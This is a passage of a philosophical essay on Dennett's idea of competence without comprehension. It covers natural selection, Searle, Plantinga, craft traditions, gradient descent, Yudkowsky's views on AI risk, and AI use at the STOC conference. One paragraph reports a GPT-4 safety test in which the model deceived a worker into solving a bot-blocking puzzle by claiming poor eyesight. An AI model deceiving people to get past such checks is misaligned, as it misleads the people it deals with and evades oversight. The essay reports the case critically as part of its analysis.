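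Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, their view gives little support to the performer claim. Competence is broader than know-how, as their example of digestion shows. A person can also know that a method works without knowing why. To turn left, a cyclist first steers slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Most cyclists do this without noticing, so they know a way to turn but don't comprehend it.

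Ryle's regress argument refutes only the idea that a separate act of thought must come before every intelligent act. Someone could still hold that a demanding performance requires understanding that shows in the performance itself. Ryle thought a climber shows such understanding in picking a way over loose rock.

### The argument in steps

Dennett never numbered his premises, but his argument goes roughly as follows:

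1. Natural selection understands nothing, yet it has produced highly capable living things.
2. A machine can carry out any computation without understanding what it is computing.
3. Comprehension comes in degrees, and no sharp line separates the things that have it from the things that lack it.
4. Comprehending something consists in having the right competences, such as explaining it and coping when conditions change, and simpler competences can combine to produce these.
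5. So comprehension is a product of competences that lacked it, and not an independent source of competence.

The first premise contradicts the maker claim and the second contradicts the performer claim, but Dennett needed the third and fourth to explain how anything came to understand. In his 2017 book, as quoted in Nagel's review in The New York Review of Books, Dennett traces all comprehension back to "uncomprehending competences" that built up into more and more capable systems.

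Dennett used the task of telling 99999999999 from 9999999999 to explain how a machine can manage without understanding. A human computer may have trouble seeing the difference. On Turing's approach, a machine can cross off one digit from each in turn until one number runs out of digits.

In the same essay, Dennett said that a processor that reliably adds numbers "sorta" understands addition. He said that a small child likewise sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and that he sorta understood E = mc². He used the word to describe a part by the job it does, without implying that it does the job as a person would. In his 2009 paper, Dennett wrote that as a machine's competence grows, the claim that it has no comprehension at all becomes less and less persuasive.

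Two things can differ without a sharp boundary between them, as dusk and night do. But if comprehension comes in degrees, nobody has to find the moment when it first appeared, and "competence without comprehension" means having some competences without certain others. The cuckoo chick can clear a nest, but it can't explain what it is doing or change its routine to suit the circumstances.

The argument reaches its conclusion partly by analogy. Every other ability that living things need comes from parts that are not alive and understand nothing, which leads to the question in the 2009 paper, "why should comprehension itself be the lone exception?" Dennett (2018), in *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, a summary of the book, pointed out that a tomato-sized object can be red although its atoms have no colour. These comparisons show that a whole can have properties its parts lack. They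 don't prove that understanding is one of those properties, so they challenge the view that it is an exception without refuting it.

### Reasons that nobody has

Dennett called the reasons behind evolved designs *free-floating rationales*. They are good reasons for a design, but neither the organism nor the process that shaped it represents them. He compared a lobster trap to the sieve a caddisfly larva uses to collect food. The two have similar features for similar reasons. The inventor of one such trap explained those reasons in a patent application, but nothing in the larva's brain represents the reasons for its sieve. The sieve evolved because the larva's ancestors got more food when they had better sieves.

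When Dennett spoke of a reason that nobody has, he meant certain facts about food and flowing water that explain why larvae with these sieves survived. Those facts were there before any biologist discovered them. Readers who want to keep the word "reason" for thoughts can call these facts causes, and the argument still works.

Dennett's favourite illustration was the termite mound. According to Tufts Now's *Why Are There Minds* (2017), the mounds of the Australian cathedral termite regulate temperature and gases in the colony, but the termites don't know this and there is "no architect termite". Dennett compared a mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which has a similar outline. A review in Prospect explains that there are reasons for both shapes, but only Gaudí had reasons in mind when he designed his.

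Gaudí could make models of the Sagrada Família in advance and explain his choices to the builders. When he died in 1926, most of the church had not been built, and others continued from his models. Revolutionaries smashed many of these in 1936, so later architects had to work out his intentions from the fragments. A biologist can discover what the shafts in a termite mound are good for, but not what any termite intended. Yet Gaudí's own brain was organised more like a termite colony than an architect's office, because it was made up of tens of billions of nerve cells, none of which understood anything about churches.

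Similar products can therefore come from very different kinds of control. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, illustrated this with two ways of running a secret mission. A commander can tell each agent only what they need to know, which works well if nothing unexpected happens, or tell everyone as much as possible about the whole plan so that they can improvise. Beavers work in the need-to-know way. They hate the sound of running water and will do almost anything to stop it, which is useful because they live behind dams. When the zoologist Lars Wilsson played them recordings of running water, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

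### Cranes and skyhooks

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett pictured evolution as lifting designs from the simple to the complex. A *skyhook* would lift a design without resting on anything that evolved earlier, as a miracle would. A *crane* speeds up the lifting but is itself a product of earlier, slower evolution. Sex is a crane because it can bring together useful mutations from different ancestors. So is endosymbiosis, in which one cell took in another and kept it alive, so that each gained the benefit of over a billion years of separate evolution. Dennett counted language and culture as cranes too. He wrote that people who doubt natural selection keep finding cranes when they look for skyhooks.

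He used the straightedge to show how people can make tools better than the ones they started with. People make straightedges with the help of earlier straightedges, but the line doesn't go back forever, and the first ones were crude. Machinists can even make a flat surface without a flat one to copy. They take three rough metal plates and work them against one another in pairs, turning them from time to time, until every pair fits. Two plates alone could end up as a shallow dome and a matching bowl. If one plate bulges by an amount *a*, a plate that fits it must bulge by −*a*. With three plates,

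a = −b, b = −c and c = −a

which is possible only if all three bulges are zero. The machinists understand what they are doing, so this isn't design without a mind. But it does count against the intuition that precision can come only from something at least as precise.

### Four kinds of creature

Dennett sorted creatures into four grades according to how they find out what works. He named three of the grades after the psychologist B. F. Skinner (who studied learning by reward), the philosopher Karl Popper and the psychologist Richard Gregory.

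| Creature | How it improves | How it might come to avoid a poisonous berry |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Natural selection over generations | Animals born with a taste for the berry die, and their kind becomes rare |
| Skinnerian | Trial and error during its life | It eats one, gets sick and stops eating them |
| Popperian | Testing actions in its head first | It expects from similar berries that this one would make it sick |
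| Gregorian | Tools, words and methods that others devised | It reads a warning sign |

A Skinnerian creature can die of its first mistake. A Popperian creature is safer because it can test an action in its head first, so that, in Popper's phrase, its hypotheses can die in its stead. To do this, it needs some information about the world in its head, though not a copy of the world. A Gregorian creature can use things that contain other people's discoveries. A pair of scissors makes its user more capable even if the user could never have invented it, and Dennett thought words do the same for thinking.

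Real animals only partly fit the lower grades. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, compared those grades with a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates. He added a grade for animals that learn by association that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. This takes no trial and error, and a nematode worm with 302 nerve cells can do it. Researchers have reported trial-and-error learning in bees, crabs and crickets, but not in spiders or worms. If the reports are complete, every animal that learns by trial and error can also learn by association, but some animals learn only by association. That supports the idea that some grades build on others, though researchers may not have run the right experiment on spiders.

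Dennett makes the broader claim that trial and error lies behind every improvement in behaviour. Learning by association is a problem for this claim, unless we count the natural selection that produced the ability to learn. His main argument doesn't depend on the claim, because a worm that learns by association presumably doesn't understand what it learns either.

Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett’s Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, asked how a Popperian creature could have evolved from a Skinnerian one. If an animal tests actions in its head, something in there must reject the bad ones. The outside world can't do it, and if Dennett puts a judge inside the head, he has to explain the judge. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, admitted that he had said too little about this and suggested that feelings first sort the options. A rat that gets sick once after eating something with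 a new taste will avoid that taste. Similarly, a possible action might arouse a quick feeling of disgust or attraction before the animal tries it. This needs no judge, but Dennett offered it only as a sketch and called all four creatures "cartoons".

To explain how people became Gregorian, Dennett proposed that words began as *memes*, Dawkins's term for ways of behaving that people copy from one another. On this view, people used words before they understood them, and understanding grew slowly out of the practice. Clatterbuck replied that words are useful only to creatures that already cooperate and can notice the relations that words pick out, so some of the understanding may have had to come first. Dennett thought language and cooperation could have developed together from simple imitation. That is possible, but he offered no detailed history and couldn't say for certain why other apes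 never took the same path.

### Plantinga on trusting an evolved mind

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that people who accept that natural selection produced their minds, and who also deny that there is a God, undermine their own beliefs. He first published the argument in 1993:

1. If there is no God and evolution produced our minds, the probability that our minds are reliable is low.
2. So anyone who believes this account of our origins, and sees that it makes reliability improbable, has a reason to distrust all their beliefs.
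3. Those beliefs include the account itself, so nobody can rationally accept it.

Natural selection favours useful behaviour, and Plantinga thought false beliefs could produce it just as well as true ones. He imagined a prehistoric man called Paul who wants to pet a tiger but survives because he believes the best way to pet it is to run away. In *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011), Plantinga supposed that each of a person's beliefs is as likely to be false as true. If the person has 1,000 independent beliefs, the probability that at least three-quarters of them are true is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸.

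Dennett rejected the first step. He argued that hearts are reliable pumps and eyes are reliable sources of information because animals that get things right generally do better than animals whose senses mislead them. Researchers have also measured the eagle's sight and the owl's hearing without assuming that natural selection made them good.

Plantinga's arithmetic is correct, but he treats beliefs as if they were drawn at random, much as Dembski treated problems. Paul's false belief saves him only because he also has an odd desire to pet tigers. If he runs away from everything he wants to pet, he will also run away from his dog. A true belief about tigers helps him whether he wants to avoid them, hunt them or warn his children.

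Plantinga could answer that the people who measure eagles' eyesight are relying on their own minds, whose reliability he questions. But any defence of the human mind has to use one, including a theist's argument that God made it reliable. A more serious difficulty is that selection favours accuracy only about things that affected our ancestors' survival and reproduction, so people who are right about tigers may still be wrong about the origin of species. Dennett answered that people have developed scientific methods that find and correct errors in their natural abilities, much as they used poor straightedges to make better ones.

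### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle argued in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that running a program can never be enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows the rules to match the symbols by shape and pass other symbols out. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker is answering. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand the questions or his answers.

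Searle's example is a case of competence without comprehension, so he and Dennett both rejected the performer claim. They disagreed about whether such competences could ever combine to produce comprehension.

The best-known reply to Searle, which Dennett accepted, is that any understanding would belong to the whole system rather than to the man in the room, who does the job of a computer's processor. A Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single nerve cell in her brain does, so the man's ignorance doesn't prove that the system lacks understanding. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, and that the English-speaking one couldn't report what the other understands.

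Dennett also thought the story was persuasive mainly because it leaves out how big such a program would have to be. If the program needed a trillion simple steps for each word, a person doing one step a second would take more than 30,000 years to produce a single word. Few people can picture that process well enough to trust their intuition about whether it understands anything.

This weakens Searle's intuition but doesn't prove him wrong. He also argued that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand. Yet a computer that simulates a person doing addition really does add. The dispute depends on whether understanding is more like rain or addition, and we can't settle that by imagining a man in a room.

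### Nagel's doubts

In his review of the 2017 book for The New York Review of Books, Nagel accepted Dennett's point about competence without comprehension but objected to his account of consciousness. Dennett called consciousness a "user-illusion", comparing our experience of the world and of ourselves to the folder icons on a computer screen, which help the user by hiding what is happening inside the machine. Nagel replied that when he looks at the American flag he is immediately aware of red stripes, and that no description of his brain fully captures the experience. He thought Dennett denied something obvious because it didn't fit his materialism.

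This counts against Dennett's theory of comprehension only if comprehension requires conscious experience. Understanding often comes with a feeling of understanding, but people also have that feeling when they are wrong. Someone could agree with Nagel about the red stripes and with Dennett about how a mechanic can work out why an engine overheats.

Nagel had gone further in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), where he doubted that natural selection could explain either consciousness or reason. He suggested that nature may tend to develop towards certain goals, including the existence of minds. First Things' *On not explaining consciousness* notes that he remained an atheist. The maker claim would still be false if Nagel were right, because such a tendency is not a mind and has no knowledge of how to make anything.

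### The charge that Dennett redefines comprehension

Some critics think that Dennett is no longer describing comprehension when he treats it as a collection of competences. In *Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?*, Grabarczyk (2019) accepted the distinction between competence and comprehension but argued that Dennett never explains how people got from the first to the second. Grabarczyk said that when he comprehends something, he knows how he arrived at the answer, whereas a word he is searching for just pops into his mind.

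Grabarczyk argued that Dennett's theory of words leaves out meaning. Some British friends visiting him in Poland saw the word "kurczaki", which means chickens, on a shop window. They liked the sound and began to use the word for anything bizarre. If people can copy a word without its meaning, as these friends did, Dennett needs to explain how they acquire the meaning too, or he is assuming part of the understanding he set out to explain.

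Dennett (2020), in *Comment on "Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?"*, conceded that he had treated meaning perfunctorily. He tied comprehension to the practices of explaining and persuading. People understand things better because they try to explain them, which then lets them explain more. He saw no paradox in this, since many things in evolution develop together in small steps.

Dennett thought that two performances with the same result can involve different understanding. If a child copied a weaverbird's nest blade by blade, he expected the processes in the two brains to be very different, and an experimenter could reveal this by putting unusual obstacles in their way. So he could agree with Queloz and Beckmann that two systems with identical track records may still differ, but he held that the difference is nothing more than what the child could do and the bird couldn't.

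Biologists once faced a similar complaint about life. They explained growth, metabolism and reproduction one at a time, and today hardly anyone thinks life itself is something further to explain. Dennett expected the same to happen with comprehension. He may be right, but biologists can describe the mechanisms of life in detail, and nobody can yet describe in similar detail how a person grasps a proof.

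### What Dennett did not claim

Dennett thought comprehension was important and that people really have it, though it is partial and uneven. His slogan "competence without comprehension" can give the opposite impression. In his 2012 essay, he wrote that for people it is "almost always the right way" to seek competence through comprehension, which is why schools are right to want more than rote learning.

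Dennett also thought comprehension makes possible some designs that blind search would not reach. Genetic engineers have made tobacco plants that glow because they carry a firefly gene, and he put the probability of such plants arising without human help at nil. A person can imagine a better design several changes away and plan how to reach it, where natural selection would get stuck.

Dennett's view is therefore compatible with a limited version of the maker claim, that some things need a maker who understands a good deal about how to make them. He added that a process without understanding produced these makers.

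### Dennett on learning machines, 2017 and 2023

In 2017 Dennett saw machine learning as a return to design without comprehension, since it produces programs that work for reasons their users may not know. In his summary of the book, he asked whether scientists might stop trying to understand and simply use the results, as a bacterium benefits from its own machinery without understanding it, but he thought there were good reasons to keep trying. He worried "that we will over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools" and give them authority beyond their competence, and he hoped they would remain tools rather than become collaborators. This worry is consistent with his 2009 remark that growing competence makes it harder to deny all comprehension, because a machine can have some comprehension and still have much less than people suppose.

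In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (October 2023), published almost a year after ChatGPT's release, Dennett said he had largely failed to foresee large language models. He was spending nearly all his energy warning that they could produce "counterfeit people", whom others would mistake for real ones, and that this could destroy the trust on which civilisation depends. In an essay in The Atlantic, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called for a ban on creating counterfeit people. A program can pose this danger without comprehending anything, because it only has to be good at passing for a person.

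In the same interview he described a safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4, in which the model got a worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out by claiming to have poor eyesight. According to Tufts Now, Dennett said the model had apparently figured out that it was in a test and evaded control. But the researchers had given the model its task and carried out some of the steps for it. The model did deceive the worker, but Dennett credited it with more understanding than the test had shown, the mistake he had warned against in 2017.

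## Makers who do not understand what they make

Hume imagined a shipbuilder who makes fine ships by copying other people's, without understanding what makes them fine. If real makers can work like that, they cast doubt on the maker claim even for things people make on purpose. Several research teams have looked for such makers in craft traditions. Engineers who train neural networks are a newer case. They can describe the training in detail but usually can't explain how the finished network does its job.

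### Canoes

In 1908 the French philosopher Alain applied Darwin's reasoning to boats. He wrote that every boat is a copy of another boat, and that nobody copies a very badly made one because it sinks within a voyage or two. He concluded that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats".

Rogers and Ehrlich (2008), in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, looked for traces of such a process in Polynesian canoes. One people began to settle the region 2,500 to 3,000 years ago, and their descendants developed different designs on different islands. Rogers and Ehrlich listed 134 features from descriptions of traditional canoes in ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji. They classed 96 features as functional because these might affect whether a crew survived, such as the way builders lashed the outrigger to its supports. The other 38 were symbolic, such as carved figureheads and inlaid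 shell.

For each pair of island groups, the researchers counted the features that only one of the two had and divided by the number that at least one had. If two groups had 20 features between them and shared 15, the distance between them would be 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. The groups differed less in functional features than in symbolic ones, which suggests that the functional features had changed more slowly. When the researchers reassigned features to the two categories at random, they got a difference that large only 56 times in 10,000. They inferred that the sea had eliminated most changes to the working parts. In some models of long canoe voyages, the chance of dying is around 50 percent.

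The canoes show that builders kept what worked. This fits Alain's idea, but it would also fit builders who knew why their designs worked. Someone who understands why an outrigger works has good reason to leave it alone, and Rogers and Ehrlich allow that people may have chosen their changes carefully. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* adds that selection is hard to separate from biases in how people pass on their culture. For example, islanders might have copied whatever the most respected builder did.

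### Bows

Researchers can ask living makers what they understand about the things they make. The Hadza of northern Tanzania make their own bows and get most of their meat by hunting with them. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and, with Robert Boyd, studied what the hunters knew about bows. The researchers interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps.

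The researchers asked each maker to predict how a small change to a bow would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the shot. One question was about brace height, the distance from the string to the inside of the bow. Raising it generally slows the arrow, because the string then pushes the arrow over a shorter distance. They compared the answers with experiments and engineering studies, and found that the makers understood some of the trade-offs in a bow's design but not others. Some of the makers' design choices seemed to follow custom.

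Older Hadza bow makers knew no more than younger ones about how a bow works, and no one stood out as an expert. This is surprising, because Hadza boys start making bows as young as three. A lifetime of making and shooting bows doesn't seem to fill the gaps in a maker's understanding, presumably because a hunter with a good bow has little reason to build bad ones and compare.

So people can make an excellent bow that they only partly understand. This refutes the maker claim only if the claim requires full understanding. Harris said makers were more likely to understand some key parts of the design than others, and he didn't think researchers had to choose between understanding and tradition as explanations. The Hadza makers also inherited a finished design. The people who improved the bow over thousands of years may have understood it better than those who make it now.

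### Wheels that improve

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues studied whether people need to understand a device to improve it. They had students in Lille, France, try to improve a wheel and tested their understanding as they went. The wheel had four spokes and rolled down a one-metre track. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible settings.

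Two things determine how fast such a wheel goes. It speeds up more easily if the weights are close to the axle. But it gets a better start if the weights on the top and forward spokes are further out, because their weight then helps to turn it. The fastest wheel is a compromise between the two.

The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries and saw the previous student's last two settings and their speeds. Each student then looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Someone guessing at random would average 3.3 out of 10.

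In the 14 chains that passed on only settings and speeds, the first students' last wheels averaged about 124 metres per hour, a speed that covers the track in 29 seconds. The fifth students' last wheels averaged about 146 metres per hour, which covers it in just under 25 seconds. The best possible wheel would have taken about 23 seconds. The average understanding score was 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

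In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory of what made the wheel fast. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, and 18 got one that covered neither. Students who received a theory about one factor tried a narrower range of wheels. They did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other.

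However, the students mostly avoided settings that would have made the wheel worse in both respects, so they were not experimenting blindly. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved in the study, said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that an imperfect understanding of a technology isn't the same as none.

### The case for technical reasoning

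In a 2020 article, François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud, psychologists in Lyon, argued that tools improve over generations largely because people can reason about how physical objects behave. They call this ability technical reasoning and think that researchers who attribute technology to copying have overlooked it.

If they are right, understanding should have risen in the wheel experiment. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team's account on Springer Nature Communities, describes what the team thought was wrong with the test. "No difference" was one of three possible answers but was never correct, so a student who assumed that all three would be right equally often would choose it about a third of the time and get those questions wrong. Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group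 that never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

The flaw they identified would have lowered everyone's score, so it could have hidden a small rise in understanding. But such a rise wouldn't show that understanding made the wheels faster. Someone who inherits a fast wheel and sees its speed is well placed to work out why it is fast, so the faster wheels may have improved people's understanding.

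A later experiment by Osiurak's team is better evidence for technical reasoning. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, they gave participants only partial or degraded information about what earlier participants had done, and the device still improved. People can't copy what they haven't seen, so the participants must have filled in the gaps, either by reasoning or by trying things out.

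*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third run of the experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg. Scores on the test of ten pairs of wheels were not clearly related to the speed of the wheels people built. But when the researchers graded the written theories from 0 to 4, people with better theories tended to have built faster wheels, and the theories improved from the first participant in a chain to the fourth. The fifth participants, who knew that nobody would read their theories, wrote worse ones. The researchers concluded that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels, although they had practised building them.

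They have a point, but grading theories is also flawed. Each person after the first had read the previous person's theory, and people can copy a good theory without understanding it, just as they can copy a good wheel. A test on unfamiliar wheels is harder to pass by copying.

In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd replied to Osiurak and Reynaud that they had claimed only that people can improve a technology without coming to understand it better, not that reasoning plays no part. They also pointed out that laboratory tasks have to be simple enough to solve in a short time, so participants can learn an unusual amount by looking. A person in the Arctic needs a kayak, a harpoon and warm clothes, and would not have time to work them all out alone.

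The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Reasoning probably helps people choose which changes to try, while copying preserves the changes that worked, including those nobody can explain. This is consistent with a modest version of the maker claim, that somebody has to understand *something* about a tool to improve it.

### Gradient descent on one weight

Human makers always understand some of what they do, so craft traditions can't show how much an improving process could achieve without any understanding. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, is a better test. A neural network is a long formula that turns an input into an output, mostly by multiplying and adding. Training changes the numbers the formula multiplies by, which are called weights.

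Take a network with a single weight, *w*, which has to predict taxi fares:

predicted fare = w × distance

Our one example is a 2-kilometre ride that cost 6 euros. If the weight starts at 1, the network predicts a fare of 2 euros, which is 4 too low. Engineers often square the error so that overestimates and underestimates count the same. Here the squared error is 16.

Next we find out how the squared error responds to a small change in the weight. If the weight were 1.01, the prediction would be 2.02 and the squared error about 15.84. The squared error fell by 0.16 when the weight rose by 0.01, so the slope is about −16. Calculus gives the slope exactly:

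slope = 2 × (predicted fare − actual fare) × distance = 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16

A negative slope means that a bigger weight would reduce the error. Gradient descent therefore moves the weight a little in that direction:

new weight = old weight − 0.05 × slope = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8

Then it repeats the calculation with the new weight.

| Steps taken | Weight | Predicted fare | Squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
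| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 0.75 | −3.46 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 5.98 | 0.0006 | −0.10 |

The weight approaches 3, which is the price per kilometre. The procedure used only the error and the slope, and nobody programmed in the fact that taxis charge by distance or what a price is.

A large language model has many billions of weights, and gradient descent adjusts them all by the same rule. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the model's error to calculate, for all the weights together, how a small change in each would affect that error. Gradient descent therefore doesn't have to try changes at random, as natural selection does. But it also has no plan of the finished product, and each step depends only on what would slightly improve the current model.

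### What the engineers need to know

An engineer has to understand a good deal to make this work. The data must be right, since a few night fares mixed in with the day fares would give the wrong price. The engineer also has to choose an objective, the quantity that training reduces, which in the example is the squared error.

The network's form, or architecture, also matters. Suppose taxis charge 2 euros to start and 2 euros per kilometre. A ride of 2 kilometres still costs 6 euros, but one of 5 kilometres costs 12, and no single price per kilometre fits both, so the network would need a second weight for the starting charge. The makers must also choose the step size carefully. If we multiply the slope by 0.3 instead of 0.05, the weight jumps from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92, and gets further from 3 each time.

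The engineer doesn't need to know that the answer is 3. With one weight, anyone can read the answer afterwards and see what it means. With billions, each weight affects many outputs and each output depends on a great many weights, so people learn almost nothing from reading them. Researchers have recovered some of what networks learn, such as the chess ideas in AlphaZero, but AlphaZero was already playing superbly by then.

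Engineers who build language models are in the same position as Adrian Thompson with his evolved circuit, on a far larger scale. They understand how to train a model, but they don't know how to set its billions of numbers themselves so that it can translate a sentence. They could not have built the model if they had needed to know that.

Someone who knows how to train a network knows how to make it in an ordinary sense, as a farmer knows how to produce wheat. The maker claim can be defended in this sense, but it is then no use in a design argument. Paley's watchmaker had to comprehend how the watch was constructed, whereas a farmer produces wheat without comprehending how a grain is constructed.

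### Yudkowsky's two views

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that building AI much more capable than people would probably lead to human extinction. Some readers doubt that anyone could build such AI without first understanding intelligence. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that gradient descent has produced the recent advances in AI without requiring engineers to understand intelligence, and that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything.

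Natural selection shows that, in principle, a process can produce highly capable things without understanding them. But it took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human brains, so it doesn't show that people can do the same in a reasonable time. The record of gradient descent is better evidence on whether they can.

In another part of the supplement, *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare language models with Deep Blue. People wrote Deep Blue's code by hand, so a programmer can inspect it and see what any piece does. Engineers know a language model's architecture equally well, but this doesn't tell them what the individual weights are for. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers grow such systems.

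They suspect that intelligence has general principles that people could discover, because the same kind of brain that chipped hand axes later designed nuclear reactors. They also think it would be extremely dangerous to build a superhuman system before discovering those principles. People may be able to make a capable thing without understanding it, but still need to understand it to make it safe. Similarly, people bred dogs long before anyone knew about genes, but could not reliably avoid inherited diseases in the dogs.

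Yudkowsky once held a different view. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalled a draft he published in 2002 that described the levels of organisation in human intelligence and used the same levels for AI. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether he was staying too close to the human pattern. Yudkowsky called the alternative a "Completely Alien Mind Design" and replied that, even if such a mind was possible, it was probably too difficult for engineers to build, because they couldn't understand something so alien while putting it together.

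His reply combined the maker claim with the likeness claim. If people can build only minds they understand, and can understand only minds somewhat like their own, then any mind they build will be somewhat like theirs. The argument is valid, and it explains why someone who knew evolution had made minds without understanding them could still expect AI to resemble people. But its conclusion depends on engineers putting a mind together piece by piece.

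By 2008 Yudkowsky had come to regard the reply as an excuse. He thought someone who really understood intelligence could build it in many forms, and that people who don't understand flight suppose a flying machine needs feathers. He changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was writing, about a physical effect that steered events towards an outcome without thinking or evolving. The effect gave him a third example beside human intelligence and natural selection, and he began to think about what processes that steer the future have in common. Gradient descent has since undermined his 2002 reply in a different way, because engineers no longer have to understand a mind to build it.

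### Understanding inherited from text

The maker claim requires a maker who understands, but gradient descent understands nothing, and the engineers don't understand the solution it finds. A defender can still point to the people who wrote the textbooks, proofs, computer programs and arguments in the training text, most of whom understood their subjects. On this view, a model can do chemistry because chemists understood chemistry and wrote it down. Descartes made much the same argument about the man with the plan of an intricate machine in his head.

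This is the best defence of the maker claim for language models because much of it is true. No one has built a general-purpose language model as capable as today's without an enormous amount of human writing. If we replaced the chemistry in the training text with nonsense, the model would produce nonsense about chemistry.

But human writing also records many skills that nobody understood. For thousands of years, cooks in Mexico and Central America have soaked maize in water with lime or ash. This frees niacin, a vitamin without which people who live mainly on maize can get pellagra, a deadly disease. Europeans took the maize home without the recipe, and many of them got the disease. Scientists did not identify the missing vitamin until the 1930s, but cooks had long taught the recipe without understanding vitamins. The Hadza bow makers similarly know how to make parts of their bows without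 understanding why they work.

AlphaGo Zero is a more direct test of the defence because it learned without human examples. It played games against itself, so it had no human understanding of Go strategy to inherit. Its success refutes the general rule that great skill must come from someone who already understands the task. The result doesn't settle much about language models, because there is no rulebook that would let a program learn chemistry by playing against itself.

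Engineers use a related method to train language models when a computer can check the answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers. If one attempt in eight succeeds, picking it out takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, which the checker supplies even though it has no method for solving the problem.

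In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero in this way, without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. The people who wrote the original training text contributed only the starting point for that increase.

The model's starting ability matters, though, because the checker has nothing to select if the model never gets a problem right. A team led by Yang Yue at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that, given enough attempts at each problem, models could often solve at least as many problems before this kind of training as after it. In the models they tested, the training seemed mostly to make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. That supports the defence to some extent, although a student who gets one answer in eight right is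 not yet competent.

Somebody also has to know the right answers to ordinary mathematics problems before a program can mark attempts at them. This is less of a limitation for computer code, which a program can run and test, or for proofs written in a formal language, which a program can check line by line. In those cases the program can recognise a solution that no person has found.

The defence is weakest when a model solves a problem that had defeated every mathematician, because the solution can't have been in the text. One can reply that the model combined ideas that people had understood separately, as human discoverers often do. But then the understanding in the text was only part of what produced the solution, just as each small correction was only part of what produced Hume's ship.

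### Proofs their authors can't explain

Theoretical computer scientists, who study what computers can and can't do efficiently, now have to deal with this in practice. Papers at STOC, one of their main conferences, consist largely of mathematical proofs. Its program committee of 99 researchers introduced new rules for the 2027 conference and gave its reasons in *Explaining the New Policies*. The committee wrote that AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers that solve or make progress on important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". Such authors probably couldn't explain their result or say what questions it raises.

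The committee was also worried about the number of submissions. STOC had received about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027. STOC later listed 1,665, even though the new rules allow each author no more than five. Authors can no longer submit anonymously, and the organisers post every paper publicly. STOC also requires all listed authors to be human and to disclose any substantial use of AI.

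Every paper needs a video as well. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should last 20 to 30 minutes and give evidence that the authors understand their work. AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to appear and give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

That last rule would make little sense if the maker claim were true of the authors. If only someone who understood a proof could produce it, a good paper would be enough to show that its authors understood it, without a video. This was a fairly safe assumption for most of the history of mathematics, but the committee no longer makes it.

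A defender of the maker claim can answer that the AI system is the real author of these proofs and understands them. Whether or not the system understands them, the people who submit the papers can produce valuable mathematics without understanding it, as a factory owner can produce good watches without being a watchmaker.

The committee has a practical reason to want authors who understand their own papers. STOC selects good papers, but researchers also go there to learn from one another, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions is of little use to them. A correct proof establishes that a theorem is true, but researchers also want to know which idea made the proof work and where else they could use it. They usually learn that by talking to someone who knows.

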